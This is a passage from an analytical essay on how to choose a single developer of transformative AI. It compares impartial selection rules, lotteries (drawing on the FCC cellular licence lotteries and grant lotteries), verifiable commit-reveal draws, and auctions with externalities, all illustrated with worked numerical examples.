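With three candidates, even the first of these requirements is impossible to meet. Suppose A names B, B names C, and C names A, and the rule picks A. If A had named C instead, both other candidates would have named C, so C would have had to win. A's own vote therefore affects whether A wins, so the rule isn't impartial. The same argument works if the rule picks B or C.

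In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let candidates name as many others as they like, or nobody. They proved that an impartial rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee the winner any fixed share, however small, of the top candidate's votes. If there are only two candidates and they name each other, the rule picks one of them, say A. If B then withdraws its vote, that can't affect whether B wins, because the rule is impartial. A therefore still wins, with no votes to B's one.

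Their solution is for the organiser to split the candidates at random into two groups, one that votes and one that supplies the finalists. The finalist with the most votes from the voting group wins. The voters can't win, and the organiser ignores the finalists' votes, so nobody can improve their own chance of winning by lying.

On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular candidate. The most popular candidate is a finalist half the time, and when it is, each of its supporters has a one-in-two chance of being in the voting group. So on average the organiser counts at least a quarter of its votes, and the winner always has at least as many counted votes as any other finalist.

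Alon and colleagues also proved that no impartial rule can guarantee more than half. Felix Fischer and Max Klimm reached that limit in *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013). Their rule puts the candidates in a random order and makes the first one the provisional winner. Each later candidate challenges the provisional winner in turn. The organiser counts votes for the challenger only from candidates that have already lost, and the challenger takes over if its count at least equals the provisional winner's total. If the candidate it replaces voted for it, that vote is then added to its total. Lying can't help a candidate, because the organiser uses its vote only after it has lost.

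*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that the guarantee rises to two-thirds if every candidate must name exactly one other. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that the guarantee approaches three-quarters if the most popular candidate has very many votes, but that won't help choose among a handful of AI developers.

### An example with four developers

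Suppose developers A, B, C and D must each name the rival they consider safest. A names B, B and C name A, and D names C. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and D has none.

If the candidate with the most votes wins, A wins. But if B votes for D instead of A, all four have one vote each, and a random tie-break gives B a 25% chance of winning instead of none.

Suppose the organiser applies the two-group method by drawing two developers to vote and making the other two finalists, with a coin toss to settle ties. There are six possible draws. If B and C vote, both name A, and A beats D. If A and D vote, B and C get one vote each, and a coin toss decides between them. If A and B vote, neither has named a finalist, so a coin toss decides between C and D.

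In the random-order method, suppose the order is D, B, C, A. D starts as the provisional winner. B challenges, ties D at zero votes and takes over. C then replaces B, because D has dropped out and its vote for C now counts. Finally, A challenges with B's vote. C has also named A, but C's vote doesn't count while C is the provisional winner. A ties C at one vote and wins.

Over all the possible draws and orders, the chances are as follows:

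| Developer | Votes | Most votes wins, if all are honest | Two groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Ensuring honesty therefore makes the choice of developer much worse. The developer that its rivals trust most loses at least half of the time, and the two-group method sometimes picks the one that nobody trusts.

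### Blocs and bought votes

These guarantees assume that candidates care only about whether they win and don't make deals with each other. Developers of transformative AI would probably care who else wins and make deals.

Under an impartial rule, a candidate's vote does not affect its own chance of being chosen, so the vote is cheap to buy. In the example, if C names D instead of A, C's chance stays at 25%, but D's chance rises from 8% to 25% under the two-group method and from zero to 25% under the random-order method. If the right to develop is worth $60 billion to D, it could pay C up to $10 billion for its vote under the two-group method and up to $15 billion under the random-order method.

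The developers might not even need money. C and D could promise to name each other, or a government could tell all its companies to name only each other. An investor with large stakes in two candidates would profit if either won, and could press each to support the other.

Alon and colleagues proved that rules that withstand such coalitions can do little better than picking a developer at random. With four candidates, a rule under which no group can gain by lying together can guarantee at most a third of the top candidate's votes, while a random pick guarantees a quarter.

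A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy, since the buyer couldn't check what it had paid for. The two-group method could use one, although secrecy means little with only two voters. Fischer and Klimm's method has the better guarantee but is more exposed to bribery, because it can't keep votes anonymous. The organiser can't decide when to count a vote without knowing which candidate cast it.

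Even without deals, a developer that can no longer win may vote for a compatriot, or for the finalist it would find easiest to work with. Impartial selection removes the temptation to vote for oneself, but it doesn't make anyone vote on the basis of safety. The simplest remedy is to have people with no stake in any candidate vote instead of the candidates. That might work among companies in one country, but it is harder among states, because those without a candidate still have alliances, and the United States and China might not accept their verdict.

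### Weighted votes and vetoes

Powerful states would probably demand more than an equal vote, but a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three states have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a candidate needs a majority. Any two states can elect a candidate together, so the smallest has as much power as the others. If the shares are 52%, 24% and 24%, the largest state can choose the winner alone.

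Drawing one voter at random to choose the developer, with odds set by voting weight, makes each voter's power proportional to its weight. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, which would decide any simple majority vote but would give it only a 52% chance of choosing the developer in a random draw. Smaller states would also have a chance to choose, and the rule would remain strategy-proof. The United States would have little reason to agree unless it expected to do worse without a deal.

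A veto lets a state block a candidate but not choose one. If every state has an unlimited veto, the states may reach a stalemate. As in Forethought's project, the delay favours whoever is ahead unless a ban on outside development is already in force.

States could instead have a limited number of vetoes. In American labour disputes, the two sides often choose an arbitrator by taking turns to strike names from a list until one is left. With two states and three developers, each state strikes one, so each can rule out the developer it fears most.

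This method isn't strategy-proof either. Suppose the first state prefers X to Y and Y to Z, while the second prefers Y to X and X to Z. If the first state honestly strikes Z, the second strikes X, and Y wins. If the first state strikes Y instead, the second strikes Z, and X, the first state's favourite, wins.

The list matters even more than the tactics. If it has two American developers and one Chinese one, the United States can strike the Chinese developer, and an American one will win whatever China does. But if it has one American developer, one Chinese one and a joint project that both countries rank second, each country strikes the other's developer and the joint project wins. A limited veto can produce the compromise that random dictatorship rules out, provided both countries believe the joint project could develop the AI.

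## Could the developer be drawn by lot?

If several developers pass the evaluators' test and no vote settles the choice among them, an authority could draw lots. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to choose the developer of transformative AI this way. The main argument for it comes from the theory of war. A race is already a gamble, and it uses up a lot of resources, so rivals who drew lots at similar odds would keep their chances of winning and save most of those resources. But a badly designed lottery can waste as much as the race it replaces.

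### The race as a costly gamble

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell considers two states that want the same territory and can't divide it. If they fight, the first wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to the first state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth p and 1 − p, so both states do better by drawing lots if fighting destroys any of the value.

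Powell argues that two sides can avoid fighting over an indivisible prize by drawing lots for it, which lets them share the chance of winning. Other theorists had argued that such prizes could explain some wars, because they seem to leave no room for a deal. Powell's argument covers even states that enjoy taking risks, since the draw offers them the same gamble without the destruction of war.

An AI race adds a risk of catastrophe that a single project would reduce. Suppose two rivals have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 100. Each spends 10 on racing, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The first rival wins without a catastrophe 42% of the time, so racing is worth 32 to it after subtracting the 10 it spends. Racing is worth 18 to the second. A single project avoids this spending and has only a 5% chance of catastrophe, so drawing lots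 at the same odds is worth 57 to the first rival and 38 to the second.

Other odds would also work:

| Procedure | Worth to the first rival | Worth to the second rival | Who would rather race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 32 | 18 | |
| Draw, 30% for the first | 28.5 | 66.5 | The first |
| Draw, 50% for the first | 47.5 | 47.5 | Neither |
| Draw, 60% for the first | 57 | 38 | Neither |
| Draw, 80% for the first | 76 | 19 | Neither |
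| Draw, 90% for the first | 85.5 | 9.5 | The second |

Both rivals prefer the draw to the race if the draw gives the first rival a chance of winning between about 34% and 81%. The range is wide because the draw is worth 95 in total and the race only 50. Avoiding the costs of racing accounts for 20 of the difference, and the lower risk of catastrophe for the other 25. The rivals therefore don't need to measure their strength precisely, and could toss a coin.

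In the example, losing to the rival and a catastrophe are both worth zero. A party that considers its rival's victory worse than a catastrophe has less to gain from the draw, because the draw makes it more likely that somebody wins. At odds of 60 to 40, the second rival would rather race if it valued the first one's victory at less than about −133. A government might feel that way about an enemy, though few companies would about a competitor.

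Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. States have no guarantee that the loser of a draw won't fight. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) mention a weighted coin flip as a free way to settle who gets an indivisible prize, but consider it not credible because the loser could still fight.

### Rivals who disagree about their chances

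Powell's proof assumes that both sides agree on who would probably win. Rivals in a technology race are often too confident to agree, but in the example both can be quite overconfident and still prefer drawing lots. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each values the race at 46, slightly less than the 47.5 it would expect from a coin toss. Once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 164%, no lottery odds would be acceptable to both.

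Most of this tolerance comes from the danger of racing. If both rivals think a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 30%, the limit falls to about 128%, or 64% each. A company that is sure it will win and doubts that the race is dangerous would be very hard to persuade.

Rivals may also exaggerate on purpose to get better odds. Suppose the second rival claims a secret breakthrough that raises its chance of winning the race to 70%. If the claim is true, racing is worth 39 to it, and it will accept no less than a 41% chance in the draw. If it is bluffing, it will accept as little as 19%.

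The first rival can offer 41%, which the second will accept whether or not the claim is true, and keep an expected value of 56. Offering 19% instead leaves it with 77 if the claim is a bluff. If the claim is true, the second rival refuses, and the first faces a race worth 11 to it. The low offer is better on average if the first rival thinks the claim has less than a 32% chance of being true. Two sensible rivals can therefore end up racing even though both would have preferred to draw lots. According to Powell, private information often leads to war in this way, because the best offer usually carries some risk of rejection.

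The rivals could avoid this bargaining by agreeing on equal odds before any of them knows how strong it is. By 2026 they already knew a good deal about who was ahead, so the leaders would probably demand better odds.

### Setting the odds

Weighting the lottery by capability would help satisfy the leaders, but it would also give everyone a reason to become more capable before the draw. The economist Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) can be used to estimate how much they would spend. Suppose there are two equal rivals, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends beforehand. Each keeps spending until another unit of money buys less than one unit of expected value, which happens when each has spent a quarter of the prize's value.

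In the example, the prize is worth 95 after allowing for the 5% risk, so each rival spends about 24 and is left with an expected gain of about 24. If they had raced instead, each would have expected to gain 25. The contest for better odds therefore uses up everything the draw was supposed to save, even before counting any extra danger from the faster development.

Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, identify a similar problem in the hearings the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award radio licences. Applicants could improve their chances by spending more on lawyers and engineers, but most of that spending did nothing for the public.

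An authority could instead base the odds on something the candidates can no longer change, such as how much computing power each owned on a date before the talks began. In *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* (1993), Kwerel and Williams discussed a weighted lottery for vacant radio frequencies in which companies would get tickets in proportion to the spectrum they already used. They thought a lottery limited to existing users would probably fail in court. Newcomers might likewise challenge a lottery limited to today's AI companies, and China would object to any date on which its companies had few chips.

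Equal odds remove the reward for building up capability, but they reward adding entrants. If a third candidate joins on equal terms, the draw's value to each candidate falls to 31.7, and the first rival would leave because it gets 32 by racing. If the third candidate is a subsidiary of the second rival, the second rival holds two of the three chances. The rules would have to count companies under common control as one candidate, and governments would argue about whether the same applies to companies under one state.

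A draw could also pick a careless developer. The four developers in the earlier example have a 4%, 5%, 6% and 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, so an equal draw among them has an average risk of 10%. If a pass mark excludes the fourth, the average falls to 5%. A perfect ranking would identify the safest developer and allow a risk of 4%, but evaluators can't produce one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from excluding the worst candidate, and drawing lots among the rest adds only one percentage point of risk compared with choosing the safest.

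The weights could also reward safety beyond the pass mark. If three developers qualify and one earns a second ticket by meeting a stricter standard, its chance rises from 33% to 50%. This gives developers a reason to keep improving after they qualify, but also a reason to cheat on the stricter test, though a weaker one than a ranking would.

### The American cellular lotteries

In the 1980s the FCC used lotteries to give away licences for mobile phone networks. It had two licences to award in each of 734 local markets. For the 30 largest markets it instead held comparative hearings, in which applicants argued over who would serve the public best. Gregson writes in *Cellular licenses* that one company submitted 240 cartons of binders, and that a single extra cell site could reportedly decide who won a market.

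*Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the reasoning behind the change from hearings to lotteries. Hearings were slow and expensive, and they gave the FCC no way to separate applicants of equal merit. A lottery would be quick, and in theory it didn't matter which qualified applicant won.

The FCC decided on lotteries for the remaining markets in May 1984. Gregson's figures show how applicants responded:

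| Markets, in order of size | What applicants expected when they applied | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearings | Nearly 200 |
| 31–60 | Hearings | More than 350 |
| 61–90 | Hearings | More than 550 |
| 91–120 | A lottery | More than 5,100 |

The first group of applicants who knew there would be a lottery was about nine times as large as the group before it, although interest was already growing. In 1986 the last round for metropolitan areas drew more than 37,000 applications. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, puts the total at nearly 400,000 applications for 1,408 licences, or about 280 per licence.

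To enter the lottery, applicants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a network, but "application mills" sold them the engineering plans and financial documents they needed. One of these companies, American National Cellular, took in about $20 million before a judge put it into temporary receivership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Filings Show ANC Was Warned on Cellular Ads*. The FCC charged no application fee until 1987, and in 1993 the fee for a cellular application was still only $230.

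Many winners never meant to build anything. They included a plumber, a welder and, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless, a group of dentists and a model-train enthusiast. A buyer named Ratliffe, who flew around the country collecting licences, offered $700,000 to one winner who had hoped for $100,000. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, complained to a senator in 1985 that many applicants viewed the lottery as a "sweepstakes".

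Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels estimated that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the cellular lotteries. Spread over 400,000 applications, that is about $1,250 to $2,500 each. Hazlett adds that the Treasury lost several times that total by giving the licences away.

The lotteries also scattered the licences among many owners. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, says that the lotteries gave licences to the companies that valued them most "only by accident", and that ownership was still fragmented twelve years later. The lotteries were at least faster than the hearings. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* gives the average time from application to award as 720 days for hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for the auctions that replaced the lotteries.

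An AI lottery could avoid some of these problems. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and a working model is much harder to fake than a business plan. The authority could also forbid the winner from selling the right, so nobody would enter just to resell it. But resale was how cellular licences eventually reached companies that could build networks. Without it, nothing would correct a bad draw, so the entry test would have to be much stricter than the FCC's.

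Applicants for cellular licences also pooled their chances. In a typical coalition, the winner kept a majority stake in the licence and the other members, sometimes hundreds, received minority stakes. When the FCC banned partial settlements, applicants linked to one firm signed risk-sharing agreements instead, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*. Pools were a nuisance for the FCC because they encouraged more applications. Among a few genuine AI rivals, a pool could be useful because it would guarantee each loser a share of the winner's gains, making a draw less frightening to enter.

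The FCC's experience also shows why the rules must cover a winner that turns out to be unfit. RCR Wireless reported that applicants for seven licences sued after the commission disqualified the original winners without holding a new draw. They asked for $148 million, to be split according to each applicant's chance of winning. An AI authority could draw a complete order of candidates at the start, so that the second would take over if the first failed a later safety test. While waiting, the second would have to keep a team together without letting it do frontier work, which would be expensive and would tempt the team to carry on in secret.

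### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have used lotteries on a smaller scale and with better entry tests. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which pay for unconventional research. Reviewers first decide which proposals qualify, and each of those has the same chance of being funded.

Mengyao Liu, Vernon Choy, Philip Clarke and colleagues surveyed the scheme's applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grants, 40% favoured a lottery and 37% opposed it. Several said they supported a draw only if reviewers first removed the ineligible proposals and funded the outstanding ones.

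These figures probably overstate how readily AI companies would accept a lottery. Only 39% of the people invited to the survey replied, and past winners were more favourable than losers. A researcher who loses can also apply again or look for money elsewhere, but a company that lost the draw for transformative AI would get no second chance.

The evidence that a lottery reduces wasted effort is mixed. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), used a mathematical model to compare grant competitions with partial lotteries. When a funder supports only a few proposals, the value of the effort researchers put into applying can be about equal to the value of the funded research. A partial lottery reduces this waste because polishing a proposal that already qualifies gains the applicant nothing. But most of the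 New Zealand applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. They may not have known what the pass mark was, and AI companies would put in just as much effort if theirs were vague.

### Whether a draw is fair

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes a person's claim to something from other reasons for giving it to them. A claim is a duty owed to that person, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, a lottery can't satisfy both claims, but it partly makes up for this by giving each patient an equal chance. By the same reasoning, somewhat unequal claims might justify a weighted lottery, which gives the person with the stronger claim a better chance.

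AI companies probably don't have claims of this kind. A company's skill may be a good reason to choose it, but nobody owes the company transformative AI. States have a better case, because their citizens have a reasonable claim not to be dominated by another country. Americans and Chinese people have that claim equally, which would support an equal draw between the two countries even though the United States is ahead.

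Peter Stone defends lotteries on different grounds in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). A lottery ignores all reasons, so it keeps bad ones out of the decision. This is valuable when the good reasons don't settle the choice and any other influence would be a bribe, a friendship or a prejudice. For example, Bazelon and colleagues report complaints that in the cellular hearings the FCC often chose between acceptable applicants because of trivial differences or plain political favouritism. A president choosing among AI companies would face similar suspicions, especially if one of them had donated to the president's party.

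But a lottery also excludes good reasons for choosing one developer over another. The candidates differ in how careful they are, whom they answer to and what they would do with the technology. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a difference of one percentage point in its probability amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. If anyone could measure a difference that large, no company's interest in a fair chance could justify ignoring it.

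The argument for a draw therefore depends on how little the evaluators know. If they can tell that one candidate is clearly safer, the authority should choose it. If they can't rank the candidates that pass, a choice based on scores would be partly random anyway, and a lottery would at least be openly random. Stone's argument applies at that stage, because it requires only that the remaining evidence favours none of the candidates, even if their claims aren't equal.

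### A draw that everyone can check

Even an honest lottery can be biased. When the United States drew birthdays for military conscription in December 1969, officials mixed the capsules badly, and men born late in the year were more likely to be called up first. Rivals drawing lots for the right to develop transformative AI would also suspect fraud, and might not trust any official or machine to run the draw.

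They can avoid having to trust anyone by generating the winning number together. Suppose the first rival has agreed odds of 60%:

1. They publish the rule that the first rival wins if the result is between 00 and 59 and the second wins if it is between 60 and 99.
2. Each secretly picks a random number from 00 to 99 and attaches a long random string. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the two, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
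3. Once both fingerprints are public, each reveals its number and string, and anyone can check that they match its fingerprint.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits.

If the first rival picked 37 and the second picked 85, the total is 122 and the result is 22, so the first rival wins. The fingerprints prevent either rival from changing its number after seeing the other's. Without the long string, anyone could find a rival's number by computing the fingerprints of all hundred possibilities. Either rival can guarantee a fair draw by picking its number at random and keeping it secret, because every result is then equally likely, whatever the other does.

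The rival that reveals last can work out the result before anyone else, and may refuse to reveal its number if it is about to lose. If a refusal led to one new draw, that rival could raise a 40% chance of winning to 64%. The rules should therefore treat a refusal as a defeat. With more than two candidates, this may not be enough, because a candidate that was going to lose could refuse in order to help an ally.

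A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, would remove this problem. The parties would agree in advance on the rule and on the exact publication time of the number they will use. NIST runs such a beacon, but China would be unlikely to accept a number that an American agency could choose. In a network called drand, several organisations produce each number jointly, so no single member can predict or control it. The United States and China could set up a similar network whose members both countries trust.

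None of this protects the entry list or the odds. The cellular lotteries went wrong mainly because thousands of entrants had no plan to build a network, and even a perfectly random draw would have given many of them licences. A candidate that wanted to cheat in an AI lottery would probably target the entry test rather than the draw.

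## Could the right to develop be auctioned?

An auction would give the right to develop transformative AI to the highest bidder, and the proceeds could compensate everyone else. Governments already sell radio frequencies this way, mostly with good results. Bids for radio licences mainly reflect expected earnings, but bidders for transformative AI would also be influenced by fear of what a rival would do with it. The seller could profit from that fear, and might do the most good by not selling the right at all.

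### What auctions did for radio licences

The FCC began replacing its licence lotteries with auctions in July 1994. The first one sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million.

The second-price auction is the simplest kind to analyse. The highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 60 to one company and 40 to another. If they bid those amounts, the first company wins and pays 40. The rule is strategy-proof: neither company can gain by bidding anything else, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The licence goes to the company that values it most, and the public gets 40 that a lottery would have given away. The dentists and plumbers who entered the cellular lotteries would have had little reason to enter an auction, since they would have had to outbid the phone companies they hoped to sell to.

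Even radio spectrum auctions become more complicated when companies care who their competitors are. In Germany's 2000 auction of mobile frequencies, once only six bidders remained, there was enough spectrum for all of them. The two largest kept bidding, apparently to drive out a weaker rival, and then gave up. All six got licences, but by then the total price had risen by more than half, to about €50 billion.

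### When losers fear the winner

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how a seller can make the most money from such fears. In their model, a seller has one indivisible good. The buyer that gets it gains, and every other buyer suffers a harm that depends on who won. A company might lose a little if one rival wins and almost everything if another does. If the seller keeps the good, nobody gains or loses.

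A buyer that stays away from the sale can still be harmed by its outcome. The seller can't take money from that buyer, but it can still decide who gets the good. In ordinary auction theory, staying out is worth a fixed amount, usually zero. Here the seller can make staying out as bad as possible by threatening to sell to the rival the absent buyer fears most. The harm that rival would do is the buyer's "worst fear".

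The procedure that raises the most money works as follows when the seller knows all the gains and harms:

1. The seller announces that if exactly one buyer stays away, the good will go to the participant that would harm it most.
2. If everyone takes part, the seller calculates each possible winner's net gain, which is its own gain minus the harm to all the others.
3. If every net gain is negative, the seller keeps the good and charges each buyer its worst fear.
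4. Otherwise, the buyer with the highest net gain gets the good. It pays its own gain plus its worst fear, and each loser pays its worst fear minus the harm it actually suffers.

The seller gives everyone a tiny discount so that taking part is always strictly better than refusing.

Suppose two rivals would each gain 10 by winning and lose 30 if the other won. In a second-price auction each bids 40, the difference between those two outcomes. The winner gains 10 and pays 40, so it ends up at −30, the same as the loser.

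A seller using the other procedure offers to keep the right off the market if both rivals pay 29. If only one takes part, it can buy the right for 9. If neither does, nothing happens. A rival that expects the other to take part can pay and end up at −29, or refuse and end up at −30. A rival that expects the other to refuse can buy the right and gain 1, or refuse too and get nothing. Each therefore does better by taking part whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both refused. As the discount shrinks, the payments approach 30 each:

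| Procedure | Each rival | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale and no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-price auction | −30 | 40 | −20 |
| Threat to sell, then no sale | −30 | 60 | 0 |

The seller collects 60 for keeping something worth only 10 to either rival. High revenue from an AI auction would therefore be poor evidence that the technology was valuable, because the bidders might have paid only out of fear of each other.

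Withholding the right is also efficient here, since a sale would create 10 in value and destroy 30. A seller who cares only about revenue would withhold it because it can charge the rivals for the harm they avoid. *Audited Auctions* (2026), which studies online advertising, likewise notes that selling nothing may be best when harms far exceed the value to bidders.

The title of the 1996 paper refers to Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them and received $900 million in American aid in 1994, while Russia reportedly cancelled debts of about the same size. Ukraine had other reasons to give up the arsenal, which would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year to maintain.

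### Charging the losers

Selling can still be worthwhile if one developer would do much less harm than the others. Suppose three developers have these gains and harms:

| Winner | Its own gain | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 5 | | 25 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 45 | | −55 |

The seller chooses A and charges it 110, which is the 60 A gains from winning plus the harm of 50 it would suffer if the rival it fears most won. B pays 35 because A's win harms it by 10, while a win by C would have harmed it by 45. C pays 5. The seller collects 150 in total, including 40 from B and C, which get only a winner they fear less.

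In an ordinary auction, A would pay up to 110 to stop C but only 65 to stop B. Its bid would depend on which rival it expected to win if it lost, so it would have no single value to reveal.

The seller's power depends on its willingness to carry out its threats. In the two-rival example, a government that sold to one rival after the other refused to pay would earn about 10. If the sale would harm its citizens by more than that, the government would prefer to back down, and rivals that expected this would not pay.

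The rivals could also agree not to take part. Jehiel and colleagues show that such a pact is unstable if the rivals can't pay each other, because each gains by taking part alone. If they can pay each other, they can usually find a pact that leaves them all better off, though a seller that anticipates the pact can tempt one of them to break it. The United States and China could avoid paying an auctioneer by promising each other not to buy, but if they could keep that promise, they could probably also agree to stop racing.

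### What bids cannot reveal

An authority would hold an auction partly because it didn't know what the right was worth to each developer. It also wouldn't know how much harm each developer would do, and it couldn't learn this from the bids. Jehiel and colleagues consider buyers that privately know both their own gain and the harm they would cause. They prove that if a procedure gives buyers no reason to lie, a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on the harm it reports. Because that harm falls on others, it doesn't affect what the buyer is willing to pay, so the buyer would report whatever improved its chances. The seller therefore has to rely on the average harm.

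In their example, two buyers have gains and harms drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. To maximise revenue, the seller picks the buyer with the larger gain, if that gain exceeds 0.75. If the sale harmed no one else, the minimum would be 0.5. Every buyer pays at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning, and expected revenue is about 1.11, more than the good could be worth to anyone. But a buyer with a gain of 0.8 may win even if it would do 0.95 of harm, and one with a gain of 0.7 never wins, even if it would do none.

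An auction may favour dangerous developers. Suppose that success is worth 100 to each of three developers, catastrophe is worth nothing, and the true risk of catastrophe is 20% for all of them. If they estimate the risk at 5%, 20% and 35%, they value the right at 95, 80 and 65, and the most complacent one wins. The authority would still need evaluators to exclude reckless candidates before the bidding.

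It could also fine the winner for any harm that auditors found later. In the *Audited Auctions* model, such penalties affect who takes part but not how participants bid, so they could keep some harmful bidders away. But nobody could collect a fine after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a developer would have little reason to take that risk into account.

Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, points out that the 1996 model also assumes that no contract can reduce the harm. If the winner could credibly promise to go slowly or share its technology, its rivals would fear it less, and a sale that would otherwise do net harm might become worthwhile. That is a reason to let developers bid with promises as well as money.

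### Bidding with promises

The economist Harold Demsetz proposed something similar for utilities in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). A town may need only one cable network, but several companies can compete to build it, and the town can choose whichever promises customers the lowest price. According to Econlib, the economist Paul Joskow summarized the idea as competition for the market instead of competition within it. Candidates to develop transformative AI could similarly compete to offer the longest pauses, the cheapest access or the strictest safety limits.

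Williamson (1976) argued that such bidding suits some industries but works badly where the winner must provide a service for years under conditions that neither side can foresee. Once the winner has built the network and gained experience, the authority can't replace it cheaply, so the winner can ask for easier terms. In Williamson's example, cable television in Oakland, California, the winner offered a basic service for $1.70 a month but then fell behind schedule and went over budget, and the city relaxed its demands.

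Incumbents are very hard to remove even when a contract ends. The economist Mark Zupan counted 3,516 decisions on renewing American cable franchises in the 1980s, and local governments replaced the company in only seven. Many of those companies may have served their towns well, but they can't have worried much about being replaced. The dispute also influenced economics beyond utilities. According to Crocker and Masten (1996), many of the central ideas of transaction-cost economics, the study of how costly contracts are to write and enforce, came from the regulatory debates of those decades.

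The objection is stronger for AI, because nobody can write a detailed contract for a technology that nobody has built. The developer would also have to keep a promise to pause just when it was hardest to replace. And a developer that doesn't intend to keep its promises can promise the most. When an authority awards the right, it should therefore give more weight to terms it can enforce, such as a limit on the number of chips it supplies.

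Bidders can break promises to pay money as well. In 1996 NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for 63 American mobile licences, to be paid in instalments, and went bankrupt before paying most of it. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had forbidden the cancellation.

Developers could instead bid with safety work they have already done. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which a company's bid is the money it has spent on making its model comply with safety rules. The regulator rejects models below a minimum standard and pairs the others at random. Both companies in a pair may release their models, but the one with the more compliant model also gets a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In the paper's experiments, the auction raised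 compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler regulation.

The reward gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum, which an ordinary pass mark does not. But the proposal assumes that regulators can measure compliance with a single score and that higher scores cost more to achieve. Companies would also be tempted to game the score to win a monopoly, as they would with a safety ranking, so the method may work better for giving several developers modest rewards than for choosing one.

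### Granting the right early

Selling the right early could prevent rivals from duplicating each other's research. In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), the legal scholar Edmund Kitch compared patents to mining claims on American public land. A prospector could claim a promising area before knowing how much ore it held, and then explore without rivals digging nearby. Kitch argued that an early, broad patent similarly lets its owner coordinate later research. If three AI labs would each spend 10 to learn the same thing, giving one an exclusive right would save 20.

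The economists Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith replied in 1980 that rivals would race to make the claim instead. That race could waste as much as the exclusive right was meant to save. The legal scholar John Duffy later defended early patents, arguing that the public benefits from the rush because a patent claimed sooner also expires sooner. This defence doesn't help much with transformative AI, because the developer's lead might never end.

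An auction wastes less on racing than a rule that rewards the first lab to reach some milestone. If a lab pays 80 for the right, someone else can use the money, but if it spends 80 on racing, most of that is gone. The earlier the sale, the less the labs will have spent on racing by then. But early bidders know less about the technology, so their estimates of its danger will vary more, and the most complacent bidder is likely to be further from the truth. Some duplicated work is also useful, since independent teams can find each other's mistakes.

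### Taxes, procurement and a second prize

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri would keep the race but change its rewards. In an article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in the Netherlands, Naudé describes three policies:

- The government taxes the winner according to how unfriendly its AI is, up to a rate that amounts to nationalisation.
- Through public procurement, the government buys AI only from suppliers that accept its safety conditions.
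- The government offers to buy a system that falls short of the ultimate goal, so that the race has a second prize.

Their model shows how a tax and a second prize affect investment. A team wants to maximise its chance of building AGI without expecting a loss, so it invests until it only just breaks even. If no rival takes part, its chance of success is ax/(b + x), where x is its investment, a is the highest chance it could ever reach, and b is the difficulty of the research. Suppose that AGI is worth 100, a is 60%, b is 20, and each unit of investment costs 1. A second prize worth 25, which the team could win with a probability of at most 40%, would have the opposite effect from a tax:

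| Policy | Investment | Chance of building AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% |
| 50% tax | 10 | 20% |
| Tax of two-thirds or more | 0 | 0% |
| Second prize | 50 | 43% |

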